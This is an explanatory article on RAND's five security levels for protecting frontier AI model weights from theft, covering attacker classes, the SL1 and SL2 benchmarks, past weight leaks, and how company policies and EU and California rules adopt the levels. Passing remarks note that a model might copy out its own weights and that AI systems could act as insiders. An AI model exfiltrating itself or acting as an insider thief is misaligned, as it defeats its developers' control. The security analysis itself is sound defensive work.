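# RAND's Security Levels 1 and 2 as a Minimum for Frontier AI Developers

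## Why RAND ranked the security of AI model weights, 2023 to 2024

RAND's security levels are a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, for rating how well an AI developer protects its models from theft. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published the scale in May 2024. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, from a hobbyist with a few days to a state that spends a billion dollars on a single operation. SL1 and SL2 cover amateurs and opportunistic professionals. They consist largely of standard security practice, and many readers take them as the minimum for every frontier developer, meaning any company whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time.

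The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by six researchers. The report covers only the danger that someone copies a model's weights. It leaves aside other security problems, such as sabotage of a model or misuse of it through the developer's own online service.

### What a thief gains from the weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter that announced the report on May 30, 2024, describes them as representing everything a model has learned. They are expensive to produce. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including the costs of training data and algorithmic improvements.

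A thief who copies the finished weights skips all of this and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure of the model before training, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. The report puts the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. (It also gives a figure of $0.0065 per word, evidently meaning per thousand words, since four tokens make about three words.) The thief can then run the model without restrictions or monitoring. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can refuse requests or close accounts, but it can't control a copy on someone else's machines. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on the theft of research ideas, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a stolen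 idea is useful only to a group with the computers, data and engineers to exploit it, whereas a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability."

Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing when someone copies them out, and most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources.

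By 2024 there were precedents. Nevo and colleagues counted at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked beyond recall.

The earlier one concerned LLaMA, a language model that Meta began offering in February 2023, case by case, to approved researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Within days, a member of the message board 4chan uploaded a file that let anyone download it. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be filing takedown requests, but 4chan users already claimed to be running the model on their own machines. On March 8, Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could download LLaMA, tamper with it and deploy it. That June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief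 executive to ask about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'* (2023), from Hawley's office, records that they thought Meta's vetting of applicants had been minimal and that they described the model as available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight."

The other case came from Mistral, a French developer. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unknown model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On one test, its score approached that of GPT-4, then the leading model. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. Mensch did not ask for a takedown and only suggested in a comment that the poster consider giving credit. The model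 was old and Mistral had, in Mensch's words, distributed it "quite openly", so the leak is an odd example of the theft of a developer's most valuable asset, which may be why RAND hedged its count.

Both leaks reportedly happened without a break-in, after the developer had given copies of the weights to people outside the company. They are good evidence that nobody can recall weights once they are public, but weaker evidence about hacking, the subject of most of RAND's report.

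### How RAND collected its attacks and its estimates

RAND had published an interim version of the study in 2023, which VentureBeat covered for its list of about 40 ways to attack the weights. By then, developers were publicly discussing the same worry. OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to Microsoft, its technology partner.

For the final version, the team interviewed 32 experts (the concluding chapter gives the number as 31). Eight were senior information security staff at frontier AI companies, and six were other senior staff there. Six worked on information security in the national security parts of government, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. The other six were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access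 steals the weights or helps a thief. So 18 of the 32 worked, or had worked, for the kind of company the report advises. They knew the systems from the inside but also had a stake in what counts as reasonable protection. Nevo and colleagues caution that not every expert supported every conclusion.

From the interviews and the published literature the team compiled 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights. A vector made the list if the researchers could find a successful use of it in the real world. It also qualified if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that had never become public. The list goes well beyond hacking in the usual sense. Its nine categories are:

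- running unauthorized code on the developer's systems
- compromising existing credentials, for instance with a stolen password
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main defenses, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps
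- physical intrusion, up to armed break-in and military takeover
- attacks through suppliers of software, equipment or services
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

The experts then helped to score each vector for each of five classes of attacker. Scores run from 1, for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, to 5, for more than 80 percent, in steps of 20 percentage points. Each score covers a single operation against a single target, assumed to be an average technology company with only ubiquitous protections, roughly SL1. An operation succeeds if it makes real progress toward obtaining the weights, even if it does not steal them. Where attackers within a class differ widely, the score reflects whichever of them is best at that attack.

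These scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, and the team revised its drafts over several rounds and in-person workshops. Nevo and colleagues call the result a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a mathematical average. They overruled an expert only when known cases contradicted the claim, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. Experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two strongest, so the scores relevant to SL1 and SL2 are better supported.

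### The five classes of attacker and the five levels

RAND ranks attack operations, rather than the people or groups behind them, by "operational capacity," from OC1 to OC5. The figures for each class are rough upper limits.

OC1, amateur attempts, covers one person with limited professional expertise in security who has several days, up to $1,000, and no existing infrastructure or access to the target. Experienced hackers also count as OC1 when they send the same attack to many targets indiscriminately. OC2, professional opportunistic efforts, covers one broadly capable person with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some cyber infrastructure of their own. A capable hacker group also counts as OC2 when the target is a low priority for it.

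The step from OC2 to OC3 is much larger. OC3 covers operations comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million and already have major attack infrastructure. Many well-known criminal groups and industrial spies fit this description. RAND puts insiders in the same class. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems, and RAND judged that the two cost about as much to defend against. The people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model already had access to copies, so they resemble the insider more than anyone in OC1 or OC2.

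OC4 covers standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. Each involves about 100 people from several professions, including spies and specialists in physical entry, who have a year, up to $10 million, vast infrastructure and a state's legal protection. The most capable nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations to which those nations give top priority. Each involves about 1,000 people, who have years to work, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

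The security levels mirror these classes one for one.

| Level | Attackers | What a system at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Likely thwart their attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Likely thwart most of their efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Likely thwart them |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in standard operations (OC4) | Likely thwart most such operations |
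| SL5 | The top institutions in top-priority operations (OC5) | Plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The wording is weaker at the top level, where a plausible claim replaces "likely." Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both sets of definitions unchanged in July 2026.

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures it estimates a system needs to reach that level. A measure against a given attack vector first appears at the lowest level whose corresponding attackers score above 1 on that vector.

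One example is the zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not know about and so has not fixed. For finding and exploiting a single zero-day, the scores from OC1 to OC5 are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. Amateurs (OC1) have at most a 20 percent chance, so SL1 needs no measure against this attack. Opportunistic professionals (OC2) score 2, which is above the cutoff, so the countermeasures start at SL2 and also apply at higher levels, since each level includes everything in the levels below it. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so the defenses against it start at SL3.

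The same exercise on all 38 vectors puts ten at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. A developer that builds only to SL2 is therefore preparing for 15 of the 38. Nevo and colleagues adjusted the actual benchmarks with the experts rather than following the rule mechanically, partly because measures interact and partly because a good system has several layers in case one fails.

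The cutoff is somewhat questionable because a score of 1 does not mean that an attack is impossible, and RAND's authors point out that the odds of a success rise when many attackers try. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one of seven independent attempts succeeds is better than even. This is a bigger problem at the bottom of the scale than at the top, since there are presumably more amateurs than intelligence agencies. However, a success in these estimates may be only one of several steps needed to reach the weights.

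The scores also describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. A change in a score can move a defense down the scale. For example, if amateurs gained more than a 20 percent chance of finding and using a zero-day, the countermeasures would move from SL2 to SL1 under the rule.

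### Why RAND chose fixed levels

General cybersecurity frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, on which many of the interviewed experts had trained, guides each organization to define its own requirements. Nevo and colleagues granted that this makes it easier for a company to fit its security to its needs, but objected that without a common means of calibration, organizations can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker. Such differences are tolerable, and perhaps even useful, when a company risks only its own money. But a stolen frontier model could harm people who had no say in how the company guarded it, and policymakers who want to discuss the risk need to know how much protection a list of measures actually provides.

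Security standards for narrower kinds of system, such as industrial controls and cryptographic modules, are more specific and less flexible than general ones because the systems they cover have so much in common. RAND placed its benchmarks closer to these narrower standards.

The timing also mattered because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frontier safety policies in late 2023, which tie a model's capabilities to safety and security measures. Such policies often specified which attackers a model should be safe from, but in RAND's judgment they did not yet contain concrete plans for stopping them. The security levels offered companies a "rough blueprint" for those plans.

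Nevo and colleagues acknowledged that a prescriptive framework can lead a company to focus on the predefined list and lose sight of what its own systems need. That risk is real here because strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. In most cases, they write, a single open vector is enough to compromise an organization, and heavy spending against malicious code does not stop a bribed employee. Ranking all attackers on one scale is also a simplification, since OC3 includes both crime syndicates and lone insiders. They wrote that the lists represent "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and asked security teams to use the benchmarks to inform their decisions, not replace them.

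## What SL1 and SL2 require, what they cost, and what RAND recommended

Most of the measures in the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks would suit any technology company. RAND (2024) sets out the benchmarks in *Securing AI Model Weights*. By a count of its overview tables, SL1 has 26 measures and SL2 adds another 40. Thirteen of the 66 are listed under weight security. Only two, both at SL2, change how the model is trained or run.

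### SL1

A company at SL1 mostly stores its weights with an ordinary cloud provider, whose data centers already have guards. It encrypts the weights in storage and whenever they cross the internet, and logs which account opened them and when. Employees get only the access they need for their role, a rule known as least privilege, although the roles can be as broad as "engineering" or "human resources." Anyone with sensitive access uses multifactor authentication, which at this level usually means a password plus a text message or an authentication app.

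The rest is standard office IT. The company buys a firewall and antivirus software, checks the reputation of important software before adopting it, and locks idle screens. New employees get basic security training. The security team may be a single person who keeps up with the news and can handle a simple breach.

For SL1, RAND advises companies to buy established products, because systems they build themselves are more likely to introduce new vulnerabilities than to fix known ones. Even so, it expects SL1 to reliably stop only "the most trivial attackers."

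### SL2

SL2 keeps everything in SL1 and tightens most of it. RAND offers some of the figures below as examples of a suitable rule.

| Area | SL1 | SL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Mostly a standard cloud provider | Servers only, never laptops |
| Encryption of stored weights | At least 128-bit | At least 256-bit, with all keys in a key management system |
| Login for sensitive access | Password plus text message or app | Hardware security key |
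| Passwords | Often 8 characters, with a number and capitals | At least 60 bits of entropy (about a billion billion possibilities) |
| Software updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days for personal devices, 21 days for production systems |
| Security reviews | Internal, at least once a year | Penetration test by an accredited outside organization |
| Staff training | On joining | Periodic and mandatory, with fake phishing emails as a drill |
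| Response to a breach | Basic capability | Funded team, on call at all hours |

The strictest rules apply to what RAND calls sensitive interactions, which include opening the weights, using code that can access them, and changing any code or settings that affect security. Employees can do these things only from the internal network or through an encrypted connection to it. They must use the hardware key each time, or at least when more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since their last login. The system records every interaction in a log that nobody can edit.

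Under SL2, the whole development team for a model can have access to its weights, and researchers can make their own copies on other servers. The company either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches its network for them, so SL2 does not guarantee a register of every copy. In its commentary on SL2, RAND calls it critical to centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, but its detailed list does not include central management of storage until SL3.

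Two measures are specific to AI. In one, the company adds secret text before each user's prompt to limit an attacker's control over the output. In the other, adversarial training, the company trains the model on examples of known attacks. RAND considers both less reliable than most of the other measures.

SL2 also requires the company to review its suppliers' security and to protect its office with cameras, guards and shredders. The company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws, and it tells law enforcement about severe breaches. According to RAND, the main concern at this level is to leave no "blind spots," so a company that does most of the list very well but neglects email security falls short of that aim.

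Some of these defenses still depend on employees following instructions. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Nevo (2025) and Dan Lahav, who also co-wrote the 2024 report, describes a $180 USB cable that takes over any computer it is plugged into. At SL2, the company trains employees never to plug in an untrusted cable. At SL3, it disables USB ports for unapproved devices.

### One stolen password at each level

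Suppose an employee follows an emailed link to a fake login page and types in their password. If the company requires nothing else to log in, the attacker can now get into the employee's account.

At SL1 the attacker also needs the code from the text message or app. This defeats the crudest attempts, but a fake page can collect the code too and pass it to the real site before it expires. RAND cites a phishing service that gets past multifactor authentication for $400 a month and supports tens of thousands of emails. That is well within the $1,000 budget of the amateur operations SL1 is supposed to stop. In the 2022 breach of Uber, an attacker used social engineering to get past an authentication app and then ran code on other machines.

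The attacker's access now depends on whose password was stolen. Under least privilege, a human resources account should not give access to the weights. An engineer's account might, and SL1 does not forbid engineers from keeping a copy of the weights on a laptop. Commercial software can flag a suspicious login, but the only person on the security team may be asleep when the alert arrives.

At SL2, an email filter may catch the message, and the employee has probably seen a few fake ones from the security team. If the employee still falls for it, the stolen password and code do not give access to the weights, because a hardware key protects them. The key responds only to the genuine site's address, so a fake page gets nothing reusable from it. The benchmark specifies hardware keys only for sensitive interactions, so the attacker may still get into less sensitive systems and then write to colleagues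 from a real company account. The on-call team may notice this before the attacker gets any further.

An attacker who controls the employee's computer is a harder problem, since malicious software can act within the open session once the employee has used the key. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began when an attacker used a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer and then recorded the employee's keystrokes. The software's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. SL2's update deadlines and rules on remote work should prevent this kind of attack, though an attacker could still use a flaw that has no fix. Under SL3, even authorized employees can't directly read the full weights, so an intruder who takes over an account can't simply copy them.

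### What the two levels cost

RAND's benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 contain no prices. The report estimates what attackers spend but describes defenders' costs only in general terms. It notes that companies get many protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and that cost and effort "rise significantly" from level to level.

Staffing gives a rough idea of how costs rise from level to level. One person can be enough at SL1. SL2 needs qualified people on call around the clock, although a company can hire an outside team. At SL3 the security team has at least 24 people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, so a company with 1,000 employees needs 50. SL4 needs about 100. The outside penetration test and the incident response team are probably among the larger expenses at SL2, since many of the other measures are settings, policies or features of products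 a company already owns.

The five levels contain 167 measures, by the count in Nevo's talk with Lahav, so SL1 and SL2 account for about 40 percent of the list. They presumably account for much less of the cost, though the evidence is indirect. Lahav said that many AI companies worry about the expense of reaching SL3, SL4 or SL5, and that it had received only preliminary analysis so far. SL1 and SL2 did not come up as a worry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write in their 2026 follow-up that the first two levels for protecting research ideas, which resemble SL1 and SL2, impose a "minimal operational burden."

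### What RAND recommended

In its 2024 report, RAND does not tell every developer to reach SL2. The conclusion says the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required." How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do, whether that could threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether similar capabilities are available elsewhere. RAND also mentions a lively debate about how much security different models need, "if at all."

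The report uses the word "minimum" to describe what is needed to reach a level, not to specify who should be at SL2, which may have caused some confusion.

RAND's advice on the order of work is more definite. It generally recommends that a company put mature and effective versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next. This is the closest the report comes to recommending "SL1 and SL2 first." The exception is a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years, which may have to start on the slowest measures early.

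The report's most urgent advice, however, is mostly about higher levels. The summary in RAND's report lists eight priorities for frontier developers "today." The level at which each one mainly appears in the benchmarks is in brackets:

- a security plan focused on theft of the weights (no particular level)
- all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems (SL2 and SL3)
- fewer people with access to the weights (SL3)
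- interfaces that make the weights hard to copy out (SL3)
- insider threat programs (SL3)
- several layers of defense, in case one fails (SL3)
- advanced testing by outside teams that imitate real attackers (SL3)
- confidential computing, which protects the weights inside secure hardware while the model runs (SL4)

RAND judged that most of these eight measures were feasible within about a year if companies prioritized them. RAND's newsletter of May 30, 2024, also listed insider threat programs, outside testing and fewer people with access among the steps to take right away. The eight do not include multifactor authentication or software updates, probably because RAND chose measures that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented, and many of its experts understood that organizations already had many of the lower-level ones. Most of the eight go beyond SL2, so a developer that read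 the report as advice to stop at SL2 would have missed them.

RAND's later work comes closer to setting a minimum but does not set one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their first two levels "security hygiene" that most organizations handling sensitive AI techniques could implement quickly. They add that developers can probably start on the lower levels today, whatever attackers they have in mind. But they are saying what companies can do, in a framework they call descriptive. The framework covers research ideas, and a company that wants to protect those ideas must also secure the underlying weights at a suitable level, which it chooses itself. In one of their examples, a company chooses SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its ideas.

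In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four options: standards enforced by the government, authorization for companies that sell to federal agencies, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with government help. They expect enforced standards to provide the most security at the highest cost to companies, and self-regulation to provide the least security and leave practices uneven. They do not recommend one option, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become. Their version of enforced standards would include protection against nation-states, which is far beyond SL2.

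"A minimum for all" is therefore other people's interpretation of RAND's scale. It is reasonable because the levels are cumulative, so any developer aiming for SL3 or above has to meet SL1 and SL2 anyway, and because RAND describes the measures as fundamentals and industry best practice. But those who want to make the two levels compulsory need their own argument and can't simply cite RAND.

### The case for basics first

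One such argument is that experts mostly agree about SL1 and SL2, where RAND found "significant convergence" on the benchmarks. They differed over details at SL3 and over fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company that spends money on SL2 is therefore less likely to discover later that it bought the wrong things. But the experts agreed mainly on which measures belong on each list and varied more on which contribute most to security, so the consensus is of limited help to a company that can afford only half of SL2.

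The basics also block common attacks. According to figures RAND collected, 6 percent of passwords are among the 1,000 most common ones, and one in five surveyed organizations had accounts compromised through targeted phishing in 2021. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, used phishing, phone-number hijacking and similar tricks to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung.

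Weak attackers are also numerous. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. As an invented example, suppose a company faces 200 amateur attempts. If each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent, which makes the amateurs together a bigger threat than a single expert operation with a 50 percent chance. If better basic security cuts the chance per attempt to 0.01 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 2 percent.

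The example assumes that SL2 cuts the odds of each attempt succeeding a hundredfold, but RAND does not estimate the reduction. It also treats attempts as independent, although many attackers try the same trick. Those attempts all fail if the company has fixed the flaw they exploit, so the total risk is lower than the formula suggests for the same average odds. But if the company has missed the update, the first competent attempt will succeed.

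A more serious problem is that SL2 leaves out insiders. RAND acknowledges this and calls insider threats "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level." In an interview in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo described a company that lets 50 employees read the full weights and is 98 percent confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence, given what the weights are worth and the possibility of bribery or extortion.

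The 98 percent figure is hypothetical, and the calculation again assumes independence, but SL2 does nothing to limit how many people can copy the weights. SL3 caps the number at 20, but the same calculation still gives a 33 percent chance of a leak, so SL3 needs its other safeguards as well.

Those who favor doing the basics first can reply that insider programs depend on them. A company can't investigate a suspicious employee without reliable logs, and it can't restrict access to weights that are scattered across laptops. SL2 provides those logs and removes the weights from laptops. This justifies doing SL2 first, but not stopping there, because insiders may well be a larger risk than all amateur attackers combined for a developer with hundreds of researchers and very valuable weights.

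RAND estimates that some of the measures needed against the strongest attackers could take about five years to develop and deploy. They include special hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. A developer that perfects SL2 before planning for these measures may have the wrong data centers when it needs SL4. RAND's exception covers this case, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say companies should plan buildings, personnel security and supplier checks now if they might ever need them. Implementing SL2 and planning for SL4 conflict less in practice than on paper, because much of SL2 consists of products and policies that a company can adopt in months, and the people who design data centers are mostly not the people who hand out hardware keys.

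It is less obvious what a minimum would do for developers who publish their weights. RAND excludes published models, reasoning that there is no value in securing particular copies of something already public. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which draws on an interview with Nevo and Lahav, also notes that the report applies only to private models.

Before publication, however, the weights are as secret as anyone else's. The developer may still be testing what the model can do, and may decide based on the results to release a weaker version or nothing at all. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses that choice, much as Meta lost control of LLaMA in 2023. SL1 and SL2 therefore make sense for these developers until the day of release, and afterward for the next model they train.

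## How company policies and official codes used the levels, 2024 to 2025

Google DeepMind published a frontier safety policy on May 17, 2024, about two weeks before RAND's final report, and based part of it on the interim version of RAND's scale. Over the next year and a half, other companies and the European Union also drew on the scale, but few used it as a minimum for every model.

### Google DeepMind

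Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had five tiers of protection for weights. Tier 0, "status quo," consisted of standard controls such as multifactor authentication and basic access rules. The company matched only the other four tiers to RAND's scale, from "Approximately RAND L3" for tier 1 to L5 for tier 4. Tier 0's measures nonetheless resemble SL1 and parts of SL2. Google DeepMind put off specifying which models needed which tier.

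In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* replaced the tiers with RAND's levels and recommended one for each "critical capability level," a point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind described each recommendation as the minimum that the whole field should apply to models with that capability. Version 3.0, published that September, kept the same structure.

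| What the model can do | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited resources cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | SL2 | SL2 |
| Make attacks on poorly defended organizations much cheaper, for instance by automating them | SL2 | No separate entry |
| Give major help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | Not covered | SL2 (exploratory) |
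| Substantially accelerate AI development | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | SL4 |

Google DeepMind's reason for SL2 in the CBRN case is that the people who would gain most from such a model are poorly equipped to steal it. In version 2.0 it wrote that "low-resourced actors are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat." This assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and after the LLaMA leak anyone could download the model, whatever their skills. The company acknowledges in the same passage that a leak could be highly damaging, which makes SL2 look low.

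For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind expects defenders to benefit from AI too, so the net harm of a theft is unclear and does not justify security that slows innovation. It concedes in version 3.0 that well-resourced states might want such a model, and SL2 is not meant to stop them. It asks for stronger security for AI research because a thief could use the stolen model to build still more powerful ones. In version 3.0, it also relies on security to stop a model from copying out its own weights. It notes that RAND did not design its scale for this area but calls it the most useful reference available.

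In both versions, Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the benchmarks. It expects the concrete measures to change as research advances, and in version 3.0 it quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. It gives examples for SL2, including secure storage, physical security and detection of suspicious activity. But a company can call its security "generally aligned" with SL2 without having all 66 measures on RAND's first two lists, and an outsider would have trouble proving the claim false.

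Under Version 3.0, Google DeepMind may go ahead with a model that has reached one of these capability levels if it applies the recommended security level. It may also go ahead if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, for example because it would "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities. This test could allow weak security if all comparable models were poorly secured. The company can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

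The reasoning is that one company's security does little good if a thief can get the same capability elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a post accompanying version 2.0, calls security a "collective-action problem" and urges all frontier developers to work toward common standards. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the exception weakens the incentive to be the first to improve.

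### Anthropic

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, with separate requirements for security and for deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in effect from May 14, 2025, defines ASL-2 security as a system that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers," which is almost RAND's definition of SL2. Many of the measures also overlap, including security keys for highly sensitive interactions, regular staff training, outside reviews, rewards for reporting flaws and limits on where employees can store copies of the weights. However, Anthropic does not equate ASL-2 with SL2. Its list of measures is only about a page long and omits figures such as deadlines for software updates.

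ASL-3 security should leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." Anthropic names the attackers it has in mind:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organized cybercrime groups
- terrorist organizations
- corporate espionage teams
- its own employees, with the exceptions described below
- state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques

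Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, or by about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. This scope is close to that of SL3, which RAND aimed at crime syndicates and insiders. Anthropic expects ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees, in line with RAND's staffing benchmark for SL3.

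The two standards differ most on insiders. Under ASL-3, Anthropic protects against "basic" insider risk, meaning employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as anyone who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic says the dangers ASL-3 addresses do not warrant protection against the wider group. But the excluded employees are best placed to take the weights, and they are the people in Nevo's example of 50 trusted employees. On this point, ASL-3 therefore falls short of SL3 as RAND defined it.

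Anthropic set ASL-2 as the minimum for all its models. ASL-3 security applies once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons, or can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, so the higher standard was in use by late 2025.

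Anthropic requires ASL-3 security for a model that helps people with modest skills or resources to use CBRN weapons, while Google DeepMind requires only SL2 for a similar capability. Anthropic justifies the stricter standard by arguing that many more people could cause this kind of damage and that there is no clear reason to expect defenses to improve in step. Its policy also says it might lower its own requirements if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and puts the world at serious risk. In that case, it promises to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and to press the US government for regulation.

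### The other companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. By then, twenty companies had committed to publishing one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All the policies cover the security of model weights except the one from Naver, a South Korean company. In the passages METR quotes, only Google DeepMind assigns numbered RAND levels. Magic, a small developer of coding models, bases its measures on RAND's report but names no level.

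| Company | What it promises | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six areas of practice, including access management and auditing | Models with "High" capability |
| Microsoft | Protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | High-risk models, with a baseline for any model that early indicators flag for testing |
| xAI | Security sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor" | Already in place |
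| Magic | Theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors," and eventually for states | Once its models become proficient in a listed danger |
| G42 | Four security levels of its own | Rises with capability |
| Amazon | Encryption, hardware security tokens and monitoring | Already in place, with further measures at a threshold |
| Cohere | Standard controls, such as multifactor authentication and penetration tests | Already in place |
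| NVIDIA | Access for essential personnel and "rigorous security protocols" | When a model shows frontier capabilities |
| Meta | Access for a core team, or for a few experts at the highest risk | High-risk and critical-risk models |

Microsoft's wording comes closest to SL3 because it names both groups RAND put in OC3. xAI's promise also resembles SL3 but does not mention insiders. It is the boldest promise because xAI presents it as already achieved.

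A company's security levels may not match RAND's levels of the same number. At G42, an Abu Dhabi company, "Security level 2" means that even a state-sponsored group or organized crime would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, a far stricter standard than RAND's SL2. G42's level 1, for models with minimal hazardous capabilities, requires no new measures.

Lists of security measures are also hard to place on RAND's scale. Amazon's 256-bit encryption and hardware tokens both appear in the SL2 benchmark, but its servers also offer confidential computing, which RAND puts mainly at SL4. Without a named attacker, a reader can't tell what level of security these measures are meant to provide. Meta commits to the least. For moderate-risk models its security "will depend on the release strategy," and even for critical-risk models it promises protection only as far as is "technically feasible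 and commercially practicable."

### The European Code and California's law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk." A voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), written by independent experts, asked every signatory with such a model to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent." This was meant to stop well-resourced attackers below the level of a state, including insiders. The experts counted AI systems as possible insiders and extended the protection to training code, training data and research ideas.

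This was the clearest attempt in the period to use RAND's scale to set a minimum for a whole class of developers. The minimum was SL3, one level above the one many readers take from RAND.

The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), was released on July 10, 2025, and is looser. Its security commitment requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without specifying a RAND level. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the detailed measures, each signatory sets a goal specifying which attackers it intends to stop, then adopts measures to match. The measures cover insider threats, protection of unreleased weights and checks that the security works. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

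A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The exemption covers more models as open models improve, so a developer that falls behind them no longer has to protect its weights under the Code. Developers must protect the weights of all other models until they publish or securely delete them.

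CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety and security chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. For model weights, however, the minimum applies more to what a company must decide and document than to how strong its protection must be.

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties," according to the text METR reproduces. This wording includes insiders, whom SL2 mostly leaves out, and tampering, which RAND's report did not cover. But the clause doesn't set a security level or name a class of attacker, so a developer could comply with it by describing and following SL1 measures.

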